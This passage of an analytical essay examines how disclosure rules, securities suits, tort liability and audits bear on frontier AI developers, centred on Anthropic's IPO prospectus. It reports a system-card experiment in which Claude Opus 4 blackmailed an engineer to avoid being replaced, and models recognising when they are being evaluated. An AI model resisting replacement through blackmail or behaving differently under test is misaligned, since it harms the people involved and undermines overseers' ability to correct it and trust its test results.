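Reuters and the *Financial Times* saw a draft of the prospectus in September. According to Eastern Eye, it had 261 pages, of which about 80 covered risk factors and 48 described the business. The draft already contained the phrase about existential risk, so Anthropic had not added it in response to public comment on the October filing. It also already contained a warning that if models are aware that someone is evaluating them, this places "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". The risk section grew by about 13 pages between the draft and the October version, but its share of the document fell from roughly 31% to 28%. The page counts don't show whether the SEC's reviewers, the banks' lawyers or recent events prompted the additions.

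SpaceX used 38 of its more than 250 pages, or about 15%, for risk factors, including those for its rockets and satellites. It warned, for example, that people could view some of its product features as exploitative, harmful or discriminatory, and that offering them could lead to enforcement, lawsuits and a backlash from users or advertisers. It also warned about the public attention that Elon Musk attracts. The two frontier developers filled in the same form differently within five months of each other, but that difference is little evidence of whose models are more dangerous.

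Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta gave AI risk much less space in the annual reports they filed in 2025. Alphabet warned of flawed algorithms, biased data and "real or perceived social harm" that could undermine public confidence in AI. Microsoft listed offensive, illegal or inaccurate output, and added that poor development practices at Microsoft or other companies could harm individuals, customers or society. Meta's list included misinformation, deepfakes, bias, defamation and cybersecurity. Existing products can cause most of these harms. Yet Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, was by then publishing a safety framework that covered models that might deceive people and undermine human control.

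If losing control of a model is a material risk for Anthropic, it would seem to be one for a rival building similar models. The law may explain part of the difference, since Anthropic was writing a first prospectus, where leaving out a required fact is riskier than in an annual report on its own. Alphabet also has a huge advertising business, so an AI accident of moderate size would cost its shareholders a smaller share of their investment. But their disclosures differ enough to suggest that the rules leave companies a great deal of choice. Anthropic has talked about catastrophic risk since its founding, and it would have been awkward to stop when writing to investors.

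### The prospectus beside Anthropic's technical documents

Anthropic publishes a system card, a technical report on tests and safeguards, with each major model, and these cards are often more specific than its prospectus. The clearest example is the system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, which describes an experiment in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. Emails showed the model that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Even when the emails said that the replacement shared its values, the model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs. The prospectus mentions "behavior resembling blackmail" but gives neither the set-up nor the rate. These details could make investors more or less worried, because the rate was high but the testers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options.

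Anthropic's draft prospectus is vaguer than its earlier system card for Claude Opus 4.6 about whether models recognise tests, but it treats the problem as more serious. The prospectus refers to "potential" awareness. According to the system card, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, analysis suggested that the model could often tell an evaluation from real use, even when it did not say so. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, they found modest increases in some kinds of misaligned behaviour. The commentator who quoted those findings agreed with Anthropic that the effect was not yet distorting its test results much, but in the draft prospectus Anthropic called the limitation significant. Lawyers have reason to prefer the stronger warning, since investors can't easily sue over one that turns out to be overstated.

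The contrast is sharper for mistakes that Anthropic has already made. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. The company thought the errors posed no significant safety risk at that level of capability, but it admitted that the same standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models". In the equivalent warning that reporters found in the prospectus, the company says only that safeguards may be out of date, that someone may get around them, or that staff may switch them off by accident.

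The prospectus describes some past events. Anthropic told investors that in September 2025 it had detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool against roughly 30 targets, and that a few of the intrusions succeeded. It also cited its models' recent security incidents as an example of how autonomy can produce unintended results, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic had given Congress a more reassuring explanation of those incidents in a letter that it later walked back. The letter blamed a misconfiguration and said the incidents were not evidence of misaligned goals, according to a critic's list reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Both explanations could be partly true. The change fits the idea that liability to investors makes a company more careful with its excuses, but public criticism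 of the letter could also explain it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for testing and safeguarding its models, is more specific about procedure than the prospectus. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the third version provides for public risk reports every three to six months, with outside review "in certain circumstances". The same article complains that none of the policy's commitments is hard. The prospectus calls release decisions judgement calls, which avoids giving investors a fixed standard that they could later accuse Anthropic of breaking.

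Investors did get better information about money. The September draft included an estimate that safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research in a sample week in July. That figure covers only one week and depends on what the company counts as safety work. Outsiders could still use it to judge whether competition is reducing safety work, if Anthropic keeps publishing it and keeps the definition fixed. Anthropic also said in the prospectus that it had limited the release of its Mythos model because of the hacking risk, potentially giving up revenue.

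### What the critics say

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI in his newsletter thezvi, thinks Anthropic's filing plays down the danger. In his reading, it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering, and understates Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety to make it look like a normal company. He also thinks the core business plan is to automate AI research, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed.

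The quoted passages support Mowshowitz's complaint on extinction. Anthropic wrote that concerns about catastrophic risk "have been raised" inside and outside the company, which leaves open whether its managers agree. The SEC's plain-English rule calls for the active voice and concrete words in the risk factors section. Amodei has been much clearer elsewhere, putting the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan pointed out. Mowshowitz's complaint is less convincing on AI-led research, where Anthropic named the mechanism, said that its models already do part of the work and explained how a flaw could spread.

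Bhaskar Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, has a different objection, that the prospectus covers the harm AI could do to Anthropic's shareholders but omits the harm its products could do to everyone else. The wording of the warnings supports him. Anthropic wrote that a serious accident at any AI company could bring a public backlash and new regulation "that could adversely affect our business". In September, The State of AI had predicted that catastrophe would be presented this way, as regulatory exposure, damaged reputation and liability.

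Chakravorti wants a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", and suggests drawing its contents from a register of 103 AI risks that he assembled with the charity Oxfam. He says Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. His examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and a Kenyan worker who labelled toxic content. Neither involves harm by an Anthropic product, so it is unsurprising that Anthropic left them out. His argument based on Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation is stronger. Delaware law requires such companies to report periodically on how they have served the people their conduct affects, and he says Anthropic's reports describe effort more than results.

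A prospectus is for investors, and Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) called the prospectus "a fair example of the genre", though it goes a bit further than most. This largely answers Chakravorti, whose objection is then to the law rather than to Anthropic's lawyers, but it doesn't answer Mowshowitz. If managers believe there is a substantial chance that the product will destroy everything, a reasonable investor would want to know that, and the company has room in the form to say so clearly.

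### Whether investors learn anything from risk factors

Researchers have mostly studied annual reports, because the SEC began requiring a risk factors section in them in 2005. *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell, Chen, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2014) counted risk-related words in the new sections and sorted them by type, such as financial, legal and tax risk. Companies that faced more risk wrote more about it, and they wrote most about the types they faced. Share prices and measures of volatility also reflected the disclosures. The paper concluded that the sections were specific to each company and useful to investors.

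Later work suggests that much of the text is padding. In *Simultaneously Discovering and Quantifying Risk Types from Textual Risk Disclosures*, Bao and Datta (2014) used software to sort risk factors into 30 types. About two-thirds of the types had no detectable effect on how risky investors thought a company was. Some of the others made investors see less risk, perhaps because a clear description resolved a vague worry.

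Specific wording seems to inform investors better. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, measured how much of each risk-factor section consisted of names, places, dates, percentages and sums of money. Share prices reacted more strongly to reports with more of these details, and analysts assessed the companies' risk better. By this measure, the date in Anthropic's account of the Chinese hacking group counts as a specific detail, while the phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", from the most alarming sentence in the prospectus, contains none. The findings suggest that such general wording informs investors least.

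Investors can also miss published information. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared each company's reports with its earlier ones. Companies that substantially changed their wording later had lower share returns, and changes to the risk factors were especially informative about those returns. Yet share prices barely moved when the reports came out. For AI developers, this suggests that changes between reports, such as a safety warning that goes from "could happen" to "has happened", are more worth watching than the length of a first prospectus.

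Most companies' AI warnings are still generic. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin et al., 2025) examined more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies. The share that mentioned AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024. Companies most often cited legal and competitive risks, and many gave little detail on how they were addressing them. The sample is mainly companies that use AI, so the results apply only loosely to the few that build frontier models. None of these studies tested whether writing a risk factor makes a company behave more safely.

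### What the share price can and cannot show

If investors punished companies for disclosing danger, developers would have a financial reason either to reduce the danger or to hide it. Investors did not obviously punish Anthropic in its offering. By the fourth day of the company's presentations, investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were on sale, according to NDTV Profit. Anthropic priced the shares at $83, above its range of $70 to $78, and the offering grew from 825 million shares to 980 million. The shares opened at $111.50, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026), and closed the first day at $97.17, 17% above the offering price.

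These figures can't show how the warnings affected the price, because nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without them. The banks also set the $70 to $78 range after the prospectus was public, so the range may already have included a discount for the disclosed danger. A price above the range would then mean only that demand was stronger than the banks had expected. In September, reports had put the hoped-for valuation above $2 trillion, and the offering price implied roughly $1.5 trillion. That gap is equally weak evidence of a discount for danger, because between those dates Anthropic reported that quarterly revenue had grown 47% while its operating result had swung from a profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million.

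The warnings were also not new. Amodei had talked about catastrophic risk for years, and the press had described the draft prospectus a month before Anthropic published it. Some buyers may even have taken the warnings as evidence of the technology's power.

The first-day rise also has an ordinary explanation, since banks usually price new shares somewhat below what they expect the market to pay. *Litigation Risk, Strategic Disclosure and the Underpricing of Initial Public Offerings* (Hanley and Hoberg, 2012) found that companies treat a low price and fuller disclosure as alternative ways to protect themselves against lawsuits. A low price helps against Section 11 claims in particular, because investors who have made money have no loss to recover.

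Even if investors were perfectly informed, the risk of an accident might barely affect the share price. A 1% chance of an accident that halves the company's value, as in the earlier example, should lower an $83 share by only about 42 cents, far less than the $14.33 it fell between the opening and the close on the first day. Extinction would wipe out every other investment too. Mowshowitz makes this point about Anthropic's shares and bonds, which would perform identically if AI killed everyone. An investor choosing between Anthropic and a supermarket chain therefore has no financial reason to pay less for Anthropic because of that risk, even if she believes Amodei's estimate.

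Public shareholders who want the company to slow down can do little except sell their shares. The seven founders jointly control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and a separate trust elects most of the board.

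## Theory: what economic models predict

In the standard economic model of accidents, a company takes a precaution if it costs less than the liability the company expects to avoid. Suppose two extra weeks of testing would cost a developer $3 million and lower the chance of a $1 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. If the developer has to pay for the whole accident, testing reduces its expected liability by $5 million, so it tests. That is also the right choice for society, and the developer makes it without a regulator having to work out how much testing is enough.

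*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) compares lawsuits with safety rules on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. A frontier developer knows far more about its models than any agency does, which favours liability. But the developer might be unable to pay, or victims might never sue, and both possibilities favour regulation.

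Escaping suit is a simpler problem than being unable to pay damages. If there is only a 40% chance that victims trace the $1 billion accident to the developer, sue and win, the extra testing saves the company $2 million in expected damages instead of $5 million, so the company doesn't do it. Courts could correct this by multiplying damages by 2.5, but that would not help if the company couldn't pay the original sum. This is one reason to treat the two problems separately, as Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*.

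Lawmakers can also make cases easier to prove. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes how the European Union tried to do this in its revised Product Liability Directive and in a separate AI directive that it never adopted. One method is a rebuttable presumption, where the court assumes a point in the victim's favour unless the company disproves it. If such rules raised the victims' chance of proving their case from 40% to 70%, the testing would save the developer $3.5 million, so the developer would do it.

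### A company that cannot pay

The formal model of the judgment-proof company comes from Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A company spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If the accident would do harm h, society does best when the company minimises

x + p(x) × h

But a company with assets A can't pay more than A. If A is less than h, and the company has to pay for any accident it causes, it minimises

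x + p(x) × A

An injurer whose assets are worth less than the harm it could cause spends too little on care. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one. If the injurer's assets are small enough, it takes no care at all.

Suppose a developer is worth $1.5 trillion, about what Anthropic was worth at its offering price. Delaying a release would cost it $10 billion and cut the chance of a $10 trillion accident from 1% to 0.5%.

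- Society saves 0.5% × $10 trillion = $50 billion.
- Shareholders save 0.5% × $1.5 trillion = $7.5 billion.

The delay is worth five times its cost to society, but a company that considers only its shareholders' money will not choose it. Waiting would make financial sense only if the company had more than $2 trillion to lose. It would make the same decision even if the accident did $100 trillion of damage. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, pointed out in the magazine Noema that once an accident is big enough to bankrupt the company, the company has no financial reason to care how much bigger the accident gets.

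Limited assets also distort the decision whether to build a model. If a company worth $1.5 trillion would earn $30 billion from a model with an unavoidable 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $100 billion, but its shareholders' expected loss is only $15 billion, so they would build it. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that chooses a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

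These calculations assume strict liability, under which a company pays for the accidents it causes however careful it was. Most American accident law instead requires victims to prove negligence. Shavell showed that limited assets weaken the incentive to take care less under negligence than under strict liability, because a negligence rule charges nothing to a company that takes proper care. If courts would treat releasing without the delay as negligent, waiting lowers the developer's expected liability from $15 billion (1% of $1.5 trillion) to zero. This $15 billion reduction exceeds the $10 billion cost of the delay, so the developer waits.

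This result is fragile because the expected liability drops below $10 billion if the victims' chance of proving negligence is less than two-thirds, and there is no settled standard for how long a developer should test. The gain from waiting also falls back towards $7.5 billion if customers would abandon the company after such an accident regardless of fault, because shareholders would then lose most of their money either way.

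In principle, insurance solves the problem. An insurer covering the full $10 trillion at a fair price would charge $100 billion without the delay and $50 billion with it, so the developer would wait. But a developer has little reason to buy that policy voluntarily, since 85% of the premium would cover losses beyond what its shareholders could suffer. The insurer would also need to see how careful the developer was. Otherwise, the premium would be the same whether or not the developer waited, and Shavell found that compulsory full insurance would then lead companies to take no care at all.

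Insurers could not fully cover the $10 trillion accident in the example. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which applies the theory to frontier AI, uses about $20 billion as the amount they could feasibly cover, or 0.2% of the loss. Insurers might still reduce the larger risk by inspecting developers, provided the precautions that prevent a $20 billion accident also help to prevent a $10 trillion one. The paper predicts that some precautions would reduce both catastrophic and existential risks.

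Even fairly ordinary harm can exceed the assets of a small company that sells AI services. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) makes this argument about start-ups that offer legal help through AI. These start-ups can serve thousands of people cheaply, so one systematic error could do far more damage than they can pay for. Many also limit their liability in their terms of service.

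The model leaves out some reasons a developer might wait. Founders who expect to be among the victims have a reason to wait that the share price doesn't reflect, and Anthropic's founders have the votes to act on it. Diversified investors might also want the delay. If their holdings in other companies stood to lose $500 billion in the accident, their total exposure would reach the $2 trillion at which waiting pays. But managers don't normally run a developer to protect its shareholders' other investments.

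### A rival who does not wait

The cost of waiting depends partly on what competitors do. Suppose $3 billion of the $10 billion is revenue that arrives late, and $7 billion is business that goes to a rival that releases on time. The rival's model carries the same risk, and the rival faces the same choice. This is how the developer's shareholders would fare, compared with both companies releasing at once:

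| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | +$4.5 billion | −$2.5 billion |
| Developer releases | +$7 billion | 0 |

If the developer and its rival both wait, each gives up $3 billion and avoids $7.5 billion in expected losses. But each does better by releasing, regardless of what the other does. Both therefore release, even though both sets of shareholders would prefer that both wait.

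If the companies could pay for all the harm, waiting would save each $50 billion, and each would wait even if the other didn't. Competition causes the failure here only because limited assets have weakened the incentive to be careful. A law that restored the full incentive would work even if the rivals didn't trust each other.

Even unlimited liability does not make a lab answer for all the harm its racing can cause. If one lab's launch leads its rivals to hurry and a rival's model then causes an accident, the rival is liable, not the first lab. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil argues that holding the first lab liable would be neither appropriate nor feasible.

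In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI, in which only the winner's system affects the outcome. Each team has a given capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its system causes no disaster. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so safety slows a team down. The model also includes "enmity", a measure of how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, and at 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

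When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If it chose more, the trailing team would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (1), safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving enmity raises safety to 0.6 and cuts the chance of disaster to 40%. If the teams are level, the winner takes no precautions.

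"Racing to the Precipice", a model of competing AI teams, finds that adding teams or enmity between them can increase the danger. The danger also rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, which weakens the case that disclosure would make the race safer. A filing that reveals a weak safety programme might help investors put pressure on a developer, but one that reveals a narrow technical lead might make all developers hurry. I would not put weight on the model's percentages, since real developers share a market and nobody has observed a winner-takes-all race of this kind.

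### When shareholders pay shareholders

Disclosure liability doesn't fit the accident model, because damages depend on the share price. In the $10 trillion accident, it would add almost no deterrence, because the shares would already be worthless and American bankruptcy law ranks shareholders' fraud claims below those of ordinary creditors.

For smaller accidents, the main criticism of securities class actions is that the shareholders who bear the cost of damages are largely the same diversified investors who receive the money (Coffee 2006, *Reforming the Securities Class Action*). Suppose a fund owns 5% of a developer and made 5% of the share purchases that qualify for compensation. If the developer settles for $1 billion, the fund's stake loses $50 million in value. The fund receives $37.5 million after the lawyers take a quarter, so the lawsuit leaves it $12.5 million worse off.

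The people who made the misleading statement usually pay nothing. According to *Squeezing blood out of a stone* (2006), a blog post on a draft of Coffee's article, the company and its insurer typically fund the whole settlement, and a study Coffee cited found only thirteen settlements since 1980 in which outside directors paid with their own money. Coffee concluded that securities class actions achieve little compensation and only limited deterrence, but he wanted to keep them and shift the penalties to the individuals at fault. In *The Political Economy of Fraud on the Market* (2011), Bratton and Wachter reported that these suits no longer had much support among academics, for similar reasons.

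Spindler (2017), in *We Have a Consensus on Fraud on the Market—And It's Wrong*, disputed this, but his later article, *Optimal Deterrence When Shareholders Desire Fraud* (2019), is more useful for predicting behaviour. He points out there that existing shareholders will, on average, sell more shares than they buy, so they gain if the company exaggerates its value. On this view they are not innocent bystanders, and making the company pay removes a benefit they would otherwise want managers to pursue. That argument is weaker at a company such as Anthropic, where outside shareholders have little power over managers.

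Fisch (2009), in *Confronting the Circularity Problem in Private Securities Litigation*, defends private securities suits on the ground that compensating informed traders helps keep share prices accurate. She argues that accurate prices let the market discipline managers, which also benefits shareholders who never trade. The value of that discipline for AI safety depends on whether share prices reflect the danger to outsiders, and for the worst accidents they mostly don't.

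Coffee's criticism is about shares that investors trade with one another. It applies less well to a public offering, where the company itself receives the buyers' money and the founders and early investors benefit from the high price. A Section 11 payment returns some of that money to the buyers, which gives a developer another reason to be careful about what it says when selling shares.

### Do lawsuits after a disaster discipline managers?

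There is a reasonable case that disclosure and liability rules constrain risk-taking in frontier AI development. *Disasters and Disclosures* (Langevoort, 2019) describes how lawyers search for misleading statements after a disaster, going as far back as they can because an earlier start date brings more share buyers into the class action. A manager who approves a safety claim therefore has to expect that hostile lawyers may later compare it with internal warnings. The fall in the share price may also include a penalty for lost trust. Langevoort cites an estimate that reputational damage accounts for as much as 66% of the decline after a fraud comes to light.

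Langevoort thinks disaster suits have value as a deterrent, but concludes that they are "not as effective as they could or should be" at making companies disclose emerging risks or making managers attend to them. He also finds it odd that shareholders seek compensation when the risky business may have been meant to benefit them, while the people it injured "were simply put in harm's way".

He discusses a weakness that could greatly reduce the damages. After BP's Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, investors claimed that BP had misled them about its safety measures and sought damages for the full fall in the share price. The courts refused to let them sue as a class over BP's statements before the spill. BP had allegedly hidden a *risk* of disaster, so the shares had been overpriced only by the value of that risk.

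Hiding a 1% chance of an accident that halves the company's value would inflate an $83 share by about 42 cents, which is 1% of the $41.50 the share would lose if the accident happened. For buyers of 2 billion shares, damages would be $830 million if based on the inflation and $83 billion if based on the loss after the accident. Langevoort prefers the inflation measure in class actions because it matches the harm the false statement did. However, managers might accept the smaller damages as a cost of doing business.

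He sees more promise in individual suits by investors who can prove they would never have bought the shares had they known the truth. These investors could try to undo the purchase and recover much more. Funds that screen companies for social responsibility are the obvious candidates. Such a fund could require developers to complete certain safety tests and keep records showing that it relied on their answers.

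### Better information, boilerplate or silence

Suppose a developer has told customers and investors that it completes every planned safety test before release, and keeping that promise would delay release at a cost of $10 billion. Breaking it would create an expected liability to investors of $15 billion, so the company would do better to wait or withdraw the promise. If the promise brings in $2 billion of business, withdrawing it is cheaper than waiting, and the model goes out on time. The company waits if the promise brings in $12 billion.

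Disclosure liability can make a developer take a precaution only if the safety claim is worth more to the developer than the precaution costs. The size of the possible accident doesn't affect this choice. Raising the liability to $100 billion wouldn't change it either, because the developer could still avoid liability by withdrawing the claim.

According to a standard argument, all but the worst developers should end up publishing their test results voluntarily. A developer with good results will publish them, so investors will suspect those that publish nothing. The next-best developer will then publish too, and so on until only the worst is silent. This works if investors care about the result and know that every developer has run the test. If they can't distinguish a developer that failed the test from one that never ran it, silence is safer. A developer may then prefer not to run a test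 whose result it might have to explain.

Critics of investor suits think the chilling effect is large. *Sense and Nonsense About Securities Litigation* (2018) argues that class actions over-deter companies and discourage voluntary disclosure, partly because of a feedback effect. When bad news lowers the share price, the prospect of paying damages lowers it further, which increases the buyers' claims. A Heritage Foundation chapter states the general principle that a good system minimises the combined cost of fraud and of deterring it, including the cost of honest companies disclosing less because they fear a court will wrongly find them liable.

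Such mistakes are a realistic fear. After the Fundão dam collapsed in Brazil in 2015, investors separately sued the mining companies behind the dam, Vale and BHP Billiton, over similar statements about their commitment to safety. One New York judge dismissed Vale's statements as puffery, while another let the claims over BHP's statements proceed because the company had stressed safety so often. Langevoort saw little difference between the statements, and a lawyer reading both rulings might well advise a client to talk about safety less.

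Still, Langevoort thinks companies can easily overestimate the danger of talking about distant risks, which are less likely to be material and harder to connect to a later loss. He suggests that a shared reporting standard could also reduce companies' fear of disclosing them, since no company would stand out for what it disclosed. That seems promising for AI developers, whose safety reports would then be easier to compare.

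Theory therefore predicts that a developer will put broad warnings in its prospectus. It also predicts that in documents the developer publishes voluntarily, it will keep the specific claims that win business and soften the rest.

### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes a way to fix the judgment-proof problem. He argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes so large that nobody could collect compensation, and he would "pull forward" that liability. When a smaller accident shows that a developer was running an uninsurable risk, the court would add punitive damages for that risk, even though the catastrophe never happened. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he explains that the aim is for a developer to expect to pay about as much as the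 harm it expects to cause.

Take the same developer again. Without the delay, it runs a 1% chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $100 billion. Suppose the same weakness also has a 20% chance of causing a $1 billion accident that reveals it. The court would need to set punitive damages at

$100 billion ÷ 20% = $500 billion

so that the developer expects to pay $100 billion. If the delay halves both probabilities, its expected bill falls to $50 billion. It saves $50 billion by waiting, exactly what society saves, and the $10 billion delay is now easily worthwhile.

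The developer must have $500 billion to lose for the scheme to give it the full incentive. If the smaller accident had only a 2% chance of happening, the punitive damages would have to be $5 trillion, and the developer would be judgment-proof again. A developer with $1.5 trillion to lose gets the full incentive only if the smaller accident has at least about a 6.7% chance of happening. Weil accepts a version of this limit in his post for the Institute for Law & AI, saying that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots.

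A more troubling objection is that developers might prevent the warning shots without making the catastrophe any less likely. In the example, a cheap filter that halved only the smaller accidents would save the company $50 billion without reducing the risk of the large one. Weil conceded the problem in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He answered that the formula should give heavy weight to how closely the two risks move together, so that a developer pays most for accidents whose prevention would also make catastrophe less likely. I think the principle is right, but a court would have to estimate that connection for an event that has never happened. If one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and another at 0.1%, the formula gives $500 billion and $50 billion for the same accident.

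American law is another obstacle. Weil says in the same post that current law falls short because it requires provable negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution, and the award in the example is 500 times the compensation. Weil's wider plan, as Harvard College (2026) described it before his February talk, adds strict liability and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

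Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law, which compensates people for harm, mainly as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability addresses the core problem more directly. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, found that combining liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack information and injurers may escape paying. For a $10 trillion accident, where the threat of paying is weakest, the model implies relying mostly on regulation.

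*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes moving in the opposite direction from Weil. Developers that joined a system of private oversight would be protected from tort claims over harm that users cause by misusing their models. They could still face claims under statutes and claims over models that escape their control and harm outsiders. Under the deterrence model, this protection would sacrifice little deterrence against a catastrophe whose damages no developer could pay, but much more against a $1 billion fraud or cyberattack, where the threat of a lawsuit can work. The private overseers would therefore have to be at least as demanding as the courts they replaced.

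## Audits and certifications: what is checked, and a field experiment

A listed developer's annual report can include safety claims that no one outside the company has tested. The company's outside auditor examines the accounts, and the senior officers who certify the report depend on what their staff tell them.

### What the auditor examines

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's financial statements present its position fairly under accounting rules. To form that opinion, the auditor samples transactions, confirms balances with banks and customers, and tests managers' estimates. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The board sets the standards for this work, inspects audit firms, and can fine them.

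A company's accounts reflect the danger it poses to outsiders mainly through lawsuits. US accounting rules require a company to record a provision for a probable loss that it can estimate. If the loss is only reasonably possible, the company describes it in a note. Suppose a developer's model breaks into a hospital chain's computers and the chain sues. Managers expect to lose between $200 million and $600 million, and no figure in that range seems more likely than another. The company records $200 million, the bottom of the range, and discloses that it could lose up to $400 million more. The auditor asks the company's lawyers whether they agree with the managers' assessment.

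A company records no provision for an accident that hasn't happened, however likely it is. The catastrophes described in Anthropic's risk factors therefore don't affect its balance sheet, and its auditor has no reason to estimate their probability.

The auditor also reads the rest of the annual report, including the risk factors, but only to check that it is consistent with the accounts. The auditor would object if the company denied facing any serious lawsuits, because the accounts contain a $200 million provision for them. But if the company claimed that every model had passed its safety tests, the accounts would contain nothing to compare the claim with. An auditor who knows that such a claim is false must raise it with the company, but has no duty to investigate whether such claims are true.

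The same division applies in a share offering. Under Section 11, the auditor is liable only for the parts of the prospectus that it certified. Auditors also write the banks a "comfort letter" about other numbers in the document, which normally covers only figures from the company's accounting records. The letter would probably not cover Anthropic's estimate of how much of its computing power goes to safety work.

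### Signatures and controls

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that, as far as they know, each quarterly and annual report contains no material falsehood or misleading omission. This covers what the report says about safety as well as the accounts. In a second certification, they state that the report follows the reporting rules and presents the company's finances fairly. An officer who signs the second certification knowing it is false faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 for doing so wilfully.

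An officer who does not know about a failed test can honestly sign these certifications. SEC rules therefore require companies to maintain disclosure controls, which are procedures for getting information to the people who write and sign the reports. In 2021 the insurer First American Financial agreed to pay the SEC about $488,000 over a failure of these controls. Its executives had made public statements about a flaw that exposed customers' documents without knowing that the company's security staff had found it months earlier. The SEC did not have to show that the statements were false.

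The same theory could apply to a developer whose testers knew about a dangerous ability when its executives didn't. But the judge in the SolarWinds case dismissed a similar claim because a company can misjudge an incident without having a defective system. He also held that a separate rule on internal accounting controls does not cover cybersecurity.

Larger listed companies must also have their auditor report on their internal controls over financial reporting, but a newly listed company is exempt until its second annual report. On the usual timetable, the first such reports on Anthropic and SpaceX would cover 2027 and appear in early 2028. The auditor will test financial controls such as who can approve a large payment, but not who can approve the release of a model.

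Underwriters, the banks that sell a company's shares, have more reason to look at safety claims because they have a defence under Section 11 if they took reasonable care. In the leading case on that defence, *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), a federal court in New York held that underwriters had not done enough when they questioned a company's managers but did not check the answers against contracts and other records. Banks' lawyers now routinely ask for a document to support each factual claim in a prospectus. For a claim about safety testing, they would ask for the test records and might need an expert to interpret them.

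Underwriters can generally rely on the auditor for the audited accounts, unless something looks wrong, but they have no such expert for the statements about safety. Section 11 would allow for one, because it also covers engineers and other professionals who agree to be named as having certified part of a prospectus. A safety auditor who agreed to this would be liable to investors for that part, which may be why none is likely to agree.

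### One claim on its way to a signature

Suppose a listed developer wants to say in its annual report that it completes every planned safety test before it releases a model. Before its September release, it had finished 39 of 40 tests. The sentence might pass through these hands:

1. The staff who draft the report copy the sentence from the company's website and ask the head of testing to confirm it. She has the test log, so she is the person best placed to stop it. She may hesitate, because the managers who overruled her in September will see her answer.
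2. The head of research signs an internal statement that his department's part of the draft is accurate. Many companies collect such statements so that the chief executive has something to rely on. If he leaves out her objection, the people after him will probably never hear about the fortieth test.
3. The disclosure committee, usually a group of senior lawyers, finance staff and department heads, decides what the report should say. It can ask for the log and delete the sentence.
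4. Outside lawyers compare the draft with the company's other public statements. If they learn about the missing test, they will probably suggest the vaguer "we test our models before release".
5. The auditor reads the sentence, finds nothing in the accounts that contradicts it and moves on.
6. The board's audit committee reviews the draft. A director who had heard about the unfinished test from the company's risk reports could object.
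7. The chief executive and the chief financial officer sign. Either could refuse.

If everyone ignores the head of testing, she can go to the SEC. Its whistleblower programme pays 10% to 30% of the money collected when the penalties exceed $1 million.

Several of these people could block the sentence, but by the time they see it, customers have been using the model for months. The process could still influence the next release. A head of research who has to sign off on the claim every quarter may decide that finishing the tests is easier than explaining why he didn't, or he may just as well plan fewer tests, which would also keep the sentence true.

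### The Gujarat experiment

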